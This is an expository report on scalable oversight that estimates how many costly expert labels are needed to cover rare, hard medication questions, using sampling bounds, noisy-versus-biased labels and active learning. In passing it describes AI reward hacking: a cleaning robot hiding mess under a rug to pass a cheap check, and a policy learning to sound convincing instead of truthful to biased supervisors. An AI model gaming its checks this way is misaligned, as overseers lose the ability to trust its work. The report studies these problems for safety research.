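# Allocating scarce expert labels in AI oversight when rare hard cases matter most

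## The problem: costly expert judgement and rare hard cases

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems when reliable human judgement is too scarce to cover everything they do. Developers need that judgement both to train a system and to check it. If only a physician, a lawyer or a security engineer can tell a good answer from a bad one, each judgement is expensive, and the developer can buy judgements on only a small fraction of the cases the system will handle. The shortage is worst when the most important cases are rare and hard to judge, because a budget spread evenly over all cases buys few judgements on them.

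Developers train a *policy*, a rule (here usually a trained model) that maps an input to an action or answer. For a chatbot, the input is a conversation and the answer is the next reply. A common way to train a policy on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two replies to the same question, or score a single reply. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these judgements so that it can predict how a person would rate a reply nobody has read. They then adjust the policy, over many rounds, towards replies the reward model rates highly. Where people judged nothing similar, the reward model's ratings are guesses, and training pushes the policy towards replies that happen to get high ratings.

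Expert judgement is also scarce when developers check a finished policy. They give it test questions and ask people to mark the replies, often using a rubric, which is a list of criteria each worth a set number of points.

An *expert label* is one qualified person's judgement on one case. A *cheap label* is a judgement on a case by a non-expert or an AI model, and it costs less and is less reliable. The *label budget* is the number of expert labels, or hours of expert time, that a developer can buy. An expert label counts as the best available evidence of the right answer, but it can be wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people make simple mistakes when they are short of time, attention or care, and that knowledge workers increasingly pass their work to chatbots.

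### Oversight as a cost problem

The idea goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training example, so they rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under the rug, which would not satisfy a user who inspected the office thoroughly.

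Amodei and colleagues suggested using the expensive judgement occasionally and an imperfect proxy frequently. They framed this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent's performance on every attempt counts but it sees its reward for only a small fraction of them. Those attempts may be chosen at random, or the agent may request the rewards it would learn most from. How they are chosen matters a great deal when the important cases are rare.

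In this account, the robot need not be cleverer than the user. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), a blog post about the paper, described the problem as parts of the objective that are "too expensive to be frequently evaluated during training". Later writers broadened the term "scalable oversight". *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, traces it to both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes it as supervising systems whose capabilities may exceed their evaluators' ability to judge correctness. The difference matters because a bigger label budget helps only if experts can recognise a right answer. When they can, but only slowly, the problem is deciding where to use their time.

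Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that people neglect the limits on expert time. A person who investigated any one of an AI system's actions for long enough could judge how good it was, but the system takes too many actions for a project to investigate each one that thoroughly. Each action therefore gets only a little expert time, and the amount determines how subtle a fault the expert can catch. Shlegeris grants that the distinction between lacking time and lacking ability disappears when an action is so subtle that a proper investigation would use the project's whole budget. He doubts that early transformative systems, if they are not far beyond human ability, would take many dangerous actions of that sort. He also distinguishes having too few labels from getting them too late, which matters when an agent has to wait for a verdict before it acts.

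*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) also treats scalable oversight as a quantitative problem, citing both Amodei and Shlegeris, with the aim of making high-quality supervision cheaper. This reading holds only if an expert with enough time would get the case right. That premise seems safe for most medication questions, but it becomes less safe as systems move into work that their supervisors could not do themselves.

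### Rare, hard and harmful

Discussions of "edge cases" tend to conflate rarity, difficulty and the harm an error would cause. A case's rarity depends on the *input distribution*, or how often each kind of case occurs in use. Its difficulty depends on what an expert must do to reach a sound verdict. The harm depends on what happens to the person who follows the answer.

Some rare cases are easy to judge and low in stakes. Suppose someone asks how to store a medicine that a few hundred people in the country take, and the package leaflet gives the answer in one line. The question may be new to the model, but a pharmacist can grade the reply in seconds, and a slightly wrong reply will probably do no harm.

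Several doctors may be needed to reach a defensible answer even when a case is not exotic. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts part of HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written marking criteria, to Japanese practice. In one conversation, a breastfeeding woman with postpartum depression who takes 50 mg of the antidepressant sertraline asks when to take her dose so that she feels less groggy. One of the original criteria deducts 10 points from a reply that recommends splitting or skipping doses without first consulting her psychiatrist, while another awards 7 points for suggesting split or skipped doses. They conflicted because HealthBench had merged the criteria of several physicians. The Japanese reviewers changed the award to a 10-point deduction after one of them warned that stopping an antidepressant on one's own risks withdrawal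 and relapse.

Harm can also occur in common cases that are easy to judge. In *Evaluation of community pharmacists’ knowledge and real-world practices in drug interaction management*, researchers sent simulated patients to pharmacies in four Saudi cities with drug pairs that interact, such as ibuprofen with furosemide or omeprazole with clopidogrel. Pharmacists recognised the interaction in 14.9% of 134 visits. This is weak evidence that the interactions are hard to judge, because the pharmacists opened a reference in only 5.2% of the visits and 59% of the reviews lasted under a minute. An expert who looks up the pair can label such a case quickly.

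Severe errors may be rare even among failures. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human professional's work. They marked about 3% of these failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

The difficulty is greatest where all three properties meet, and a single detail can turn an everyday question into such a case. *Using simulated patient methodology to assess sick day guidance in community pharmacy* tested 64 Dutch pharmacies with an enquiry about an elderly person with diabetes who had diarrhoea. Only 25% gave sound advice, which was to adjust the patient's regular medicines for a few days or refer the patient to a doctor. The same enquiry about someone with failing kidneys who takes lithium, a drug that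 can build up to toxic levels when the body loses fluid, is far rarer and takes more knowledge to judge, and a wrong answer could put the patient in hospital.

The *hard slice* is the set of inputs that are both rare and difficult to judge or answer, and α is its share of all inputs. A separate *harm weight* measures how much an error on a given kind of case counts relative to an error on an ordinary case.

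### What an expert label costs

Recent papers that state their pay and timings put the price of an expert judgement anywhere from under a dollar to nearly a hundred dollars. The cheapest judgements take a trained reader about a minute. For *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal chatbots, two law graduates each reviewed 800 consultations and decided whether the client had supplied enough information. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for search over text and images, paid annotators with a matching academic major roughly what a teaching assistant earns. Medical work costs more. *ProMedical* (2026) paid physicians with at least five years of practice a flat fee per item, and *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) hired medical experts to check health claims from start to finish. The GDPval graders had the longest task, which was to compare whole pieces of professional work such as reports and spreadsheets.

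| Source | One judgement | Hourly pay | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | Is this legal consultation complete? | $15 | about 1 min | $0.28 |
| *MRMR* | Validate another annotator's work | $7 | 4 min | $0.47 |
| *MRMR* | Annotate a question | $7 | 10 min | $1.17 |
| *ProMedical* | Adjudicate one medical item | not stated | not stated | $4 |
| *Decide less, communicate more* | Check a medical claim | $22–35 | 20 min | $7–12 |
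| Hisada and colleagues | Review a case's criteria and grade one reply | about 10,750 yen | 15 min (planned) | about 2,700 yen |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Compare professional deliverables | about $47 | 109 min | $86 |

Several of the costs are calculated from the stated pay and time. The yen figure comes to about $17 at 155 yen to the dollar. Hourly pay in the table varies by a factor of about ten and time per item by a factor of about a hundred, so the price of a label depends mostly on how long the expert has to think. Hard cases take the longest, so their labels tend to cost the most. The Dutch pharmacy study offers a small hint of this effect, since consultations that ended in adequate advice lasted a median of five and a half minutes, compared with three for the rest.

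Research budgets probably understate what a commercial developer pays. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to grade AI output, claims to pay an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total, enough for about 23,000 hours of work (Fortune, 2026). Fortune found advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Patwardhan and colleagues priced expert time at median wages and warn that their estimates are probably too low for people so experienced. Developers must also pay for test cases to be written. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports spending about 1.6 million yuan, or 640 yuan a case, to have physicians write and check 2,500 medical cases with their rubrics.

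Labels from crowdworkers and AI models usually cost far less than expert labels, though the price ranges overlap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of labelling opinions in text, reports that three crowdworkers together cost £0.41 per example, or about 14 pence a judgement. The same study estimates that an AI label costs $0.0025 from a self-hosted model and about $0.36 from GPT-5.2 Pro, which is more than the law graduates earned per consultation. In medical grading, Hisada and colleagues paid between $0.00084 and $0.00586 for a commercial model to judge one criterion. A case has about 13 criteria, so grading a whole reply costs between one and eight cents, which is a few hundred to well over a thousand times less than 15 minutes of a physician's time.

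On average, labels from automated graders are not much worse than experts' labels. The automated grader in GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. In the Japanese study, two physicians who marked the same reply agreed on 75.6% of criteria. The best AI grader scored 0.851 on balanced F1, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, against the final verdicts of a physician-led panel, while the two physicians scored 0.756 against each other. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the AI grader did, because each physician scored higher than it did against the panel's verdicts, which drew on those physicians' own marks. On English HealthBench cases, the AI graders fell below the level of agreement between physicians. All these figures are averages over whole test sets, so a grader could score well while failing most of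 the hard cases if they make up only 1% of the items.

### A million medication questions

Suppose an assistant answers medication questions from the public. Its developer has a pool of 1,000,000 questions that reflects the input distribution. The hard slice, where wrong answers are dangerous, contains 10,000 of these questions, a fraction α = 0.01. A clinical pharmacist can label 2,000 answers.

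At the medical fact-checkers' pace of 20 minutes an item and pay of $22 to $35 an hour, those 2,000 labels would take 667 hours and cost $15,000 to $23,000. Labelling the whole pool would take about 333,000 hours, nearly 200 years of full-time work for one person, and cost $7 million to $12 million. The pharmacist could judge any question in the pool but will never judge most of them, which illustrates Shlegeris's point. At the prices in the Japanese study, an AI model could give one yes-or-no verdict on every question for $840 to $5,860.

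Suppose the developer picks the 2,000 questions at random. The expected number from the hard slice is the number of labels times the slice's share:

2,000 × 0.01 = 20.

The count varies by chance, and about 95% of such samples would contain between 11 and 29 hard questions. The pharmacist's other 1,980 or so labels go to questions that the assistant probably already answers well.

Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of dangerous errors. If the assistant is right on 99.5% of ordinary questions and half of the hard ones, its accuracy over the pool is 99.0%, and the remaining 1% includes 5,000 dangerous answers. Retraining that removed four fifths of those dangerous answers would raise accuracy only to 99.4%. Theorists quantify the shortage of labels with *lower bounds*, proofs that, under stated assumptions, no method can reach a given result with fewer than a certain number of labels or draws.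 *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives a lower bound for a hard subset of share α on which the feedback is unreliable.

If all 2,000 labels fell inside the hard slice, the pharmacist would label one hard question in five. But the hard questions aren't marked in the pool, so nobody can simply hand them over. The developer does have plenty of *draws*, which are unlabelled cases taken at random from the input distribution. A draw is cheap to look at but not to label. A *flagger* is any cheap test that guesses from the input whether a case belongs to the hard slice, such as a list of risky drugs or a small model. Its *recall* is the fraction of the slice that it catches.

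Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, faced much the same problem with real patients. They had the health records of 2.1 million adults in north-west England, a test set of 200,000, and one expert clinician to check an AI system's medication reviews. In the test set, 8,326 patients met at least one of ten prescribing safety indicators, which are fixed rules for spotting hazardous prescribing. A random sample of 300 would have contained about 12 of them. The team instead drew 100 from the patients who met an indicator, spread across all ten, and 200 from those who met none. The indicators track risk rather than difficulty of judgement, so they are only a rough proxy for hard cases. After exclusions, the clinician reviewed 277 patients, and in 46.9% of them the system had found every issue and proposed the right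 intervention. It was not feasible to compare further models and repeated runs by hand, so the team built an automated scorer from the clinician's verdicts.

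## How many expert labels random sampling needs

If the pharmacist labels 2,000 questions drawn at random, about 20 will come from the hard slice. Whether 20 is enough depends on how varied the hard questions are and how often the pharmacist judges them correctly.

### Seeing a case at all

A random draw misses a slice of share α with probability 1 − α. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss it with probability

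(1 − α)^n.

With α = 0.01 and n = 2,000, the chance of sampling no hard questions is about two in a billion. Even 299 random labels would give the developer a 95% chance of sampling at least one. In general, it takes about 3/α labels to reach 95%, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. If the hard questions were all alike, random sampling would find them easily.

They probably aren't alike. One person takes lithium and has diarrhoea. Another has been taking methotrexate, an arthritis drug meant to be taken once a week, every day. A label on the first question is little help with the second. Suppose the slice consists of 100 such kinds, each with a share of 0.0001, or 100 questions in the pool of a million. A kind with share p_i stays unseen with probability (1 − p_i)^n, and when it does, it adds p_i to the share of questions for which the pharmacist has labelled no example. The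 expected unseen share is therefore

Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n,

where the sum runs over all kinds. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, study this quantity for any large collection that people sample from, such as the fish in a pond or the words of a language.

In the example, each kind of hard question has a probability of 0.9999^2,000, or about 0.82, of staying unseen. The pharmacist can expect to see about 18 of the 100 kinds and miss the other 82, which make up about 8,200 of the 10,000 hard questions in the pool. It would take about 23,000 random labels to reduce the unseen part of the slice to 10%, and an average of about 52,000 to see every kind at least once. If the developer could pick out hard questions before paying for labels, these numbers would fall to about 230 and 520.

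Real kinds will differ in size, so a sample can miss most of the kinds but only a minority of the hard questions. Suppose ten kinds have a share of 0.0009 each and a hundred have 0.00001 each, which again adds up to 1%. After 2,000 random labels, the pharmacist would miss about 100 of the 110 kinds, but those would make up only a quarter of the hard questions.

The term p(1 − p)^n is largest when p is about 1/n, so with 2,000 labels the kinds that add most to the unseen share are those that occur about once in 2,000 questions. Rarer kinds go unseen more often but add less, and more common kinds usually turn up. But a kind the pharmacist has seen once could stand for 500 questions in the pool or for five. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, a theoretical paper from 2020, explains that when data come from many subpopulations, a learner cannot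 distinguish examples of very rare subpopulations, which it could safely ignore, from examples of subpopulations with a share of about 1/n, which it must get right to do nearly as well as possible. A developer who attaches a high harm weight to some errors can't safely ignore even the very rare ones.

The developer can estimate the unseen share without knowing how common each kind is. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once by the sample size. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that its expected value is very close to the expected unseen share. In the example with 100 equal kinds, the expected number of kinds that turn up exactly once among the 2,000 labels is 16.4. Dividing that by 2,000 gives 0.82% of all questions, which matches the formula. The pharmacist has to note which kind each question belongs to, and the estimate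 depends on how finely the developer divides the kinds. If every question counts as its own kind, the estimate will be near 100%.

General guarantees are weak at this scale. Berend and Kontorovich cite a bound under which the unseen share differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−nε²). For 2,000 labels and a difference of one percentage point, which is the size of the whole hard slice, the formula gives 1.6. Since no probability exceeds 1, this guarantees nothing. The bound is weak because it has to hold for every possible distribution, so a developer who is willing to assume something about the kinds can make a more precise prediction. If there are 100 equally common kinds of hard case, between about 74 and 89 of them will go unseen in 95% of samples.

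A model trained on a lot of pharmacology may correctly answer a kind of question that no expert has labelled. But if it gets that kind of question wrong, the random sample contains no label to correct it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) treats the shortage of examples of rare and atypical cases, rather than noise in the labels, as the main obstacle to accurate models. Expert oversight probably faces both problems at once, because the cases with the fewest labels are also the ones experts find hardest to judge.

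### Learning the answer from noisy labels

Suppose now that every question in the slice is about someone who has fallen ill while taking a certain drug, and the assistant can advise them to pause the drug or continue it. In world A, pausing is right for every hard question, and in world B, continuing is. The worlds are identical on ordinary questions. A learner that can't tell from its labels which world it is in will do badly in at least one of them, whatever method it uses. Statisticians call this a two-point argument because it reduces a large problem to two possibilities that are hard to tell apart.

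Let γ be the loss, averaged over all questions, from giving the wrong advice throughout the slice. If each wrong answer there has a loss of 1, γ equals α, or 0.01. With a harm weight of 100, γ would be 1. Because γ already includes the slice's share of all questions, a loss measured per hard question has to be multiplied by α before it goes into the bound.

An honest pharmacist recommends the right option on a hard question with probability ½ + ε, where ε is the expert's edge over a coin toss. In world A the pharmacist therefore recommends pausing with probability ½ + ε, and in world B with probability ½ − ε. Each recommendation to pause multiplies the odds in favour of world A by (½ + ε)/(½ − ε), and each recommendation to continue divides them by the same number. The average change in the logarithm of the odds, when A is the true world, is

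κ = [(½ + ε) − (½ − ε)] × ln[(½ + ε)/(½ − ε)] = 2ε × ln[(1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)] = 4ε · atanh(2ε).

Here atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which equals half that logarithm. κ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the labels in the two worlds, which measures the average evidence that one label on a hard case provides. When ε is small, κ is close to 8ε², so halving the expert's edge cuts the evidence to about a quarter. For a pharmacist who is right 60% of the time, ε is 0.1 and κ is 0.081.

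A label on an ordinary question provides no evidence about which world is the true one. A random question is hard with probability α, so a random label provides ακ of evidence on average. Evidence from independent labels adds up, so n random labels provide nακ on average.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality converts this evidence into a lower limit on the chance of error. However the learner guesses, its chance of guessing wrong in world A plus its chance of guessing wrong in world B is at least ½exp(−nακ). *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the constant from ½ to about 0.69, but the constant matters less here than the rate in the exponent. Textbooks often use Pinsker's inequality for the same step, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) finds that Pinsker's gives the tighter limit as long as the divergence is below about 1.594. In the medication example, the divergence reaches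 that value at about 1,970 random labels, and Pinsker's limit falls to zero by 2,470.

Every wrong guess costs γ, so the losses in the two worlds add up to at least (γ/2)exp(−nακ). The larger of them must be at least half of that:

loss ≥ (γ/4) exp(−nακ).

A policy can't avoid this problem by advising some people to pause and others to continue, because any improvement in one world is offset by an equal loss in the other.

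The developer needs ln(10)/(ακ) random labels to cut this bound to a tenth of its starting value, which is about 2,840 labels when α = 1% and ε = 0.1. The 2,000 random labels in the budget cut it to about a fifth of its starting value. If the developer could recognise hard questions and send only those to the pharmacist, the number of labels needed would not depend on α, and about 28 would be enough to reach a tenth.

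| Expert right on a hard question | κ | Random labels for a tenfold cut (α = 1%) | Labels if hard questions can be recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.020 | 11,500 | 115 |
| 60% | 0.081 | 2,840 | 28 |
| 70% | 0.339 | 680 | 7 |
| 80% | 0.832 | 277 | 3 |

Sixty per cent is a pessimistic estimate of a pharmacist's accuracy. The physicians in the Japanese study by Hisada and colleagues agreed on 75.6% of criteria, so each was right about 86% of the time if their errors were independent. Accuracy would presumably be lower on hard cases, but how much lower would have to be measured. Once the expert is right more than about 82% of the time, the limit is set by the chance that a random sample contains no hard questions, which would leave the learner guessing on them, rather than by noise in the labels. Cutting that chance tenfold takes about 229 random labels, even if the expert never errs.

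These numbers are lower bounds, and a real method will need more labels. A developer who follows the majority of 28 labels from a pharmacist who is right 60% of the time will still be wrong about 14% of the time. Reducing that error rate to 5% takes about 65 labels. With only the 20 or so labels on hard cases in the random sample, the error rate would be about 18%.

The calculation also gives a low estimate because it treats the slice as one lesson. If each of the 100 kinds has its own right answer, each needs its own set of about 28 labels. Even a developer who could recognise every hard question would then need about 2,840 of them labelled, which is more than the pharmacist has time for. (This matches the earlier number only because the number of kinds and 1/α are both 100.) With random sampling, the same tenfold cut for each kind would take about 284,000 labels.

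### Labels and draws

The bound in this form comes from *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a theoretical paper by a researcher at Microsoft, which presents it as an impossibility result for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Gaikwad claims in the abstract that any learning algorithm needs "exponentially many samples" to tell the two worlds apart, unless it has a "calibration oracle" that identifies where feedback is unreliable. In this report's terms, the oracle is a perfect flagger for the hard slice.

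The number of labels needed to reach a given bound on the loss grows in proportion to 1/α, so a slice half as common needs twice as many labels. A small α therefore requires many labels, but not exponentially many. The claim about exponentially many samples misreads the formula, in which the exponential describes how fast the bound falls as labels accumulate.

The benefit of the oracle also depends on whether n counts draws or labels. In Gaikwad's model, one random case arrives each round and the learner gets feedback on it, so n is the number of draws and, without a flagger, also the number of labels. With a perfect flagger, the developer still has to go through about 2,840 questions to find 28 hard ones, but needs labels for only those 28. At 20 minutes per label, that takes the pharmacist about nine hours, compared with about 950 hours to label all the questions.

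Gaikwad puts the number of queries needed with an oracle at about 1/(αε²), up to a constant. When labels are honest, random sampling achieves the same order without an oracle. The flagger therefore appears to save nothing if only draws are counted, but it saves 99 out of every 100 labels. The proof in an earlier version of the paper adds the two counts together. It repeats a comparison on one flagged case a number of times that doesn't depend on α, then adds the roughly 1/α draws needed to find such a case.

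For the medication assistant, the difference determines the budget. The developer already has a million questions, and an AI model could judge 2,840 of them for less than $20 at the prices in the Japanese study. The model would flag cases imperfectly, which raises both counts. The calculation also changes if the learner chooses its own cases, because the bound assumes that cases arrive at random.

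### Noise and bias

So far the pharmacist has been right more often than wrong, whichever world is the true one. Gaikwad studies feedback that is systematically wrong on some inputs, "like a broken compass". In the final version of the paper, a label on a hard case favours the better answer with probability ½ + wε, where w is +1 in one world and −1 in the other.

Call these worlds A and B again, and let ε be 0.1. In world A, pausing is right, and the pharmacist recommends it with probability 60%. In world B, continuing is right, but w is −1, so the pharmacist recommends continuing with probability only 40% and pausing with probability 60%. The recommendations therefore have the same distribution in both worlds.

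A learner that gets the same labels in either world can't tell the worlds apart, however many labels it gets. The KL divergence per label is zero instead of κ, and the loss in at least one of the worlds never falls below γ/2. Gaikwad's lower bound is still true under this definition, but it is far too weak, because it falls towards zero while the real loss doesn't. The upper bound fails. A perfect flagger would let the developer collect labels for hard cases faster, but those labels would contain no information about which advice is right.

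Gaikwad's earlier version defined the feedback differently. The expert favours the worse answer with probability ½ + ε in both worlds, so the labels differ between the worlds, and a developer who knew about the reversal could choose the answer the expert favours less often. But the algorithm in the proof chooses the answer favoured more often, so it would pick the worse one when the expert compares two answers. The proof works only for numerical ratings, where the earlier version assumes the bias is small enough that the better answer still has the higher average score.

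The bound in the previous sections therefore assumes honest noise, meaning that labels vary around the right answer and more of them will eventually reveal it. For example, if the pharmacist is tired and sometimes misreads a dose, the errors will tend to cancel out. Bias shifts the labels themselves, so collecting more of them makes the developer more confident in a wrong answer. This would happen if the pharmacist's reference database listed a dangerous combination as safe, because every careful lookup would produce the same error.

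Pharmacists can average 60% accuracy in two different ways. If three in five get any given question right, the developer can ask several of them the same question and take the majority answer. If they all get the same 40% of questions wrong, asking more pharmacists about one of those questions only repeats the mistake. Labels on other questions may still help, provided one principle covers all the questions and the pharmacists get most of them right. The developer should find out which situation applies before buying repeat labels. Agreement between experts isn't enough to tell, because experts who share a mistake also agree.

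Training can make a bias worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes supervisors who assign rewards based on false beliefs. If they do this consistently across many tasks, a policy may learn to be as convincing as possible, because that earns more reward than telling the truth. In the medication example, a policy trained this way would learn to give the answer that matches the faulty database.

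*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) derives a related limit. It treats human feedback as information passing through a channel of limited capacity, and proves a lower bound on the true error. As long as the capacity and the complexity of what people value stay fixed, a larger dataset cannot reduce the error below this bound. This limit comes from how much the feedback can convey, not from misleading feedback, but in both cases the developer needs a different source of information. For the medication assistant, this might be a specialist trained elsewhere or records of patient outcomes.

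### Rare states and the cost of agreement

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, reaches the same dependence on rarity from a different starting point. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation between N agents, some human and some AI, about M tasks. Each task has D possible states and an objective that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs, exchange messages and update. They succeed if, on every task, any two of them expect nearly the same value with high probability.

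The result closest to the medication example is Nayebi's Proposition 5, a "needle-in-a-haystack" bound. It covers agents with limited computing power, which can learn about one another only by evaluating single states and drawing samples. Before the first message, they must draw samples to estimate what the others expect. Nayebi proves that for any protocol of this type, there is some pair of agents with initial beliefs at least a distance ν apart for which the protocol must draw at least on the order of 1/ν samples. The formula for missing a slice gives the intuition. If the agents disagree about something that happens once in 10,000 draws, an agent that draws 10,000 samples still has a 37% chance of never encountering it.

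Nayebi then shrinks the needle as the number of states D grows, setting ν on the order of e^(−D), so the number of samples needed rises exponentially with D. For 20 states, it would be on the order of 500 million. The exponential growth comes from this choice of needle. If the hard slice keeps its 1% share, on the order of 100 samples will be enough to find it, no matter how many states the rest of the task has. A developer applying the result should therefore ask how rare the dangerous cases are, because the size of the input space alone doesn't determine how many samples are needed.

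More computing power doesn't remove the problem entirely. For agents with unlimited computing power, Proposition 3 gives a lower bound on the number of bits they must exchange, which grows in proportion to MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)], where ε is now the disagreement the agents will tolerate. This bound relies on narrower assumptions: each bit of a message may shift the likelihoods by at most a constant factor, the agents must first build a common set of beliefs by one particular method, and what they know at the start must have a special chain-like structure. The paper also gives an operation count that exceeds the number of atoms in the universe even for two agents on one task. That count comes from an upper bound, so it limits how long one protocol could take but doesn't prove that every protocol is slow.

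Nayebi concludes from Propositions 3 and 5 that reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. He argues that samples systematically under-cover rare states where losses are high. The under-coverage follows from his assumptions, at least in the worst case. But the propositions are about numbers of samples and bits and don't model a policy in training, so inevitability needs a further premise, that training will push the policy towards bad answers in unsampled states. That is plausible, given how reward models extrapolate to states without labels, but a policy could also behave well there by generalising from what it has learned in other states.

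He concludes that oversight should target the safety-critical slices instead of covering everything evenly. He suggests searching for inputs that make a system fail, reducing the number of objectives, and setting a separate error tolerance for each slice. A separate limit for the hard slice would catch dangerous errors that a high overall accuracy hides. The simpler formulas for unseen kinds support the same advice without needing a model of agents and messages. The reduction from 2,840 labels to 28 depends on finding the hard slice, but none of these results provides a way to find it.

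### Worst cases and typical cases

Each lower bound above means that, for any method, there is at least one situation in which it does badly. The noisy-label argument uses two worlds chosen to be equally plausible, with only expert labels to tell them apart. Real medication questions are seldom like that. If textbooks and earlier cases already make it 95% likely that pausing the drug is right, a developer who follows them without buying any labels will lose only 0.05γ on average. The two-point bound before any labels arrive is γ/4, but it applies to the worse of the two worlds, which here has a 5% chance of being the true one.

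The kinds of hard question may also have more in common than the formula for the unseen share assumes. Suppose the 100 kinds fall into ten families of equal size, and a policy that learns from one question in a family can answer the rest. Lithium and several other drugs might form one family, because illness raises the risk of each for the same reason. Each family has a share of 0.001, and the chance that 2,000 random labels miss it is about 14%, compared with 82% for a single kind. Even random sampling would then cover most of the slice.

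Typical cases can also need more labels than the bounds. The calculation for noisy labels assumes independent errors, so if pharmacists share a mistake, their 28 labels provide less information than 28 independent ones. The slice might make up a smaller share of cases than the developer believes, which would raise the number of random labels needed in proportion. Practical training methods may also need far more labels than the theoretical minimum.

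Which of these effects dominates depends on the policy and the questions people ask it. A developer could get some evidence by training on labels from half of the known kinds and having the pharmacist check the answers to the other half. If accuracy rises almost as much on the held-out kinds as on the trained ones, the kinds behave like a few large families. If it barely rises on the held-out kinds, the estimate of 82% unseen is closer to the truth.

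## What changes when the learner chooses which cases are labelled

The bounds for random sampling apply when the pharmacist labels randomly chosen questions. But the developer has a million unlabelled questions and can inspect any of them for almost nothing. In *active learning*, the learner picks a case, requests its label and uses the answer to choose the next one. Theorists call learning from randomly drawn labels *passive learning*. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, study the usual version of active learning, in which unlabelled cases are abundant and labels are the only limited resource.

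Choosing which cases to label can reduce the number of labels needed from a million to about twenty, or barely change it, depending on whether the labels collected so far help identify which cases to label next.

### A threshold and an interval

Suppose a drug is safe at full dose for patients whose kidneys work well, but dangerous below some level of kidney function that the developer doesn't know. If the developer sorts the questions about this drug by kidney function, the right answer is "reduce the dose" below that level and "take the full dose" above it, so the developer only has to find the boundary. Let ε be the share of questions on which the developer will accept wrong advice. A passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, because it takes roughly that many before one falls close enough to the boundary.

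An active learner starts with the question in the middle. If the pharmacist answers "reduce the dose", the boundary must lie at some higher level of kidney function, so the developer can ignore the lower half and ask about the middle of the upper half. Each label halves the number of questions still in doubt. *Activized Learning* (2011) calculates that log₂(m) + 1 labels chosen this way are as good as m random ones, so 11 labels replace about 1,000 and 21 replace about a million. The number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

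Now suppose another drug harms a fetus only if the mother takes it during a short window of pregnancy, and the developer doesn't know when that window falls. Sorting the questions by day of pregnancy no longer helps much. If the pharmacist judges the drug safe to take on one day, that rules out every window containing that day but doesn't indicate whether the harmful window is earlier or later.

Dasgupta (2005) proves this in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. He divides the line of questions into 1/ε stretches, each containing a share ε of the questions. The window may be any one of these stretches, or there may be no window. A label from one stretch shows whether that stretch is the window, but if it isn't, the label rules out none of the others. The learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε labels, whichever questions it picks and however many unlabelled ones it can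 inspect.

Choosing still saves some labels, because the learner can avoid trying the same stretch twice. For a window with a 1% share, a 95% chance of finding it takes 95 labels in different stretches or 299 random labels. The benefit shrinks when the budget is small relative to the number of places to look. Suppose the developer could sort the million medication questions into 10,000 groups of 100 similar questions. Suppose also that each of the 100 kinds of question in the hard slice forms one group, and that nothing distinguishes these groups from the rest. By labelling one question in each of 2,000 groups, the pharmacist would find 20 of the 100 kinds on average, compared with 18 by random sampling. Finding 90 would take about 9,000 labels, which is fewer than the 23,000 that random sampling needs but still far over budget.

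Almost all of these labels go towards finding the first dangerous question. Once a label has landed inside the window, the developer can find each end by halving, which takes at most 20 labels per end even with a million questions in doubt. Dasgupta shows that an interval with share w takes roughly 1/w labels to find and then only about log(1/ε) to pin down, so wide intervals need few labels. A developer who has found no dangerous questions may already have a good policy, because there may be none to find, but confirming that takes about 1/ε labels.

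Dasgupta measures how informative the available questions are with a number ρ, the splitting index. The learner must eliminate at least one rule from every pair of candidate rules that disagree on more than a share ε of inputs. A question splits these pairs by ρ if either answer would eliminate a rule from at least a fraction ρ of them. For the threshold, ρ is ½, and for short intervals it is about ε. Any learner needs at least on the order of 1/ρ labels in the worst case. About d/ρ are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is, defined as the size of the largest set of cases on which the rules can produce every combination of answers.

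Hanneke and Yang report that most classes of rules that interest theorists behave like intervals in the worst case. They explain this with the "star number", the largest number of spokes that a class allows, which is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals.

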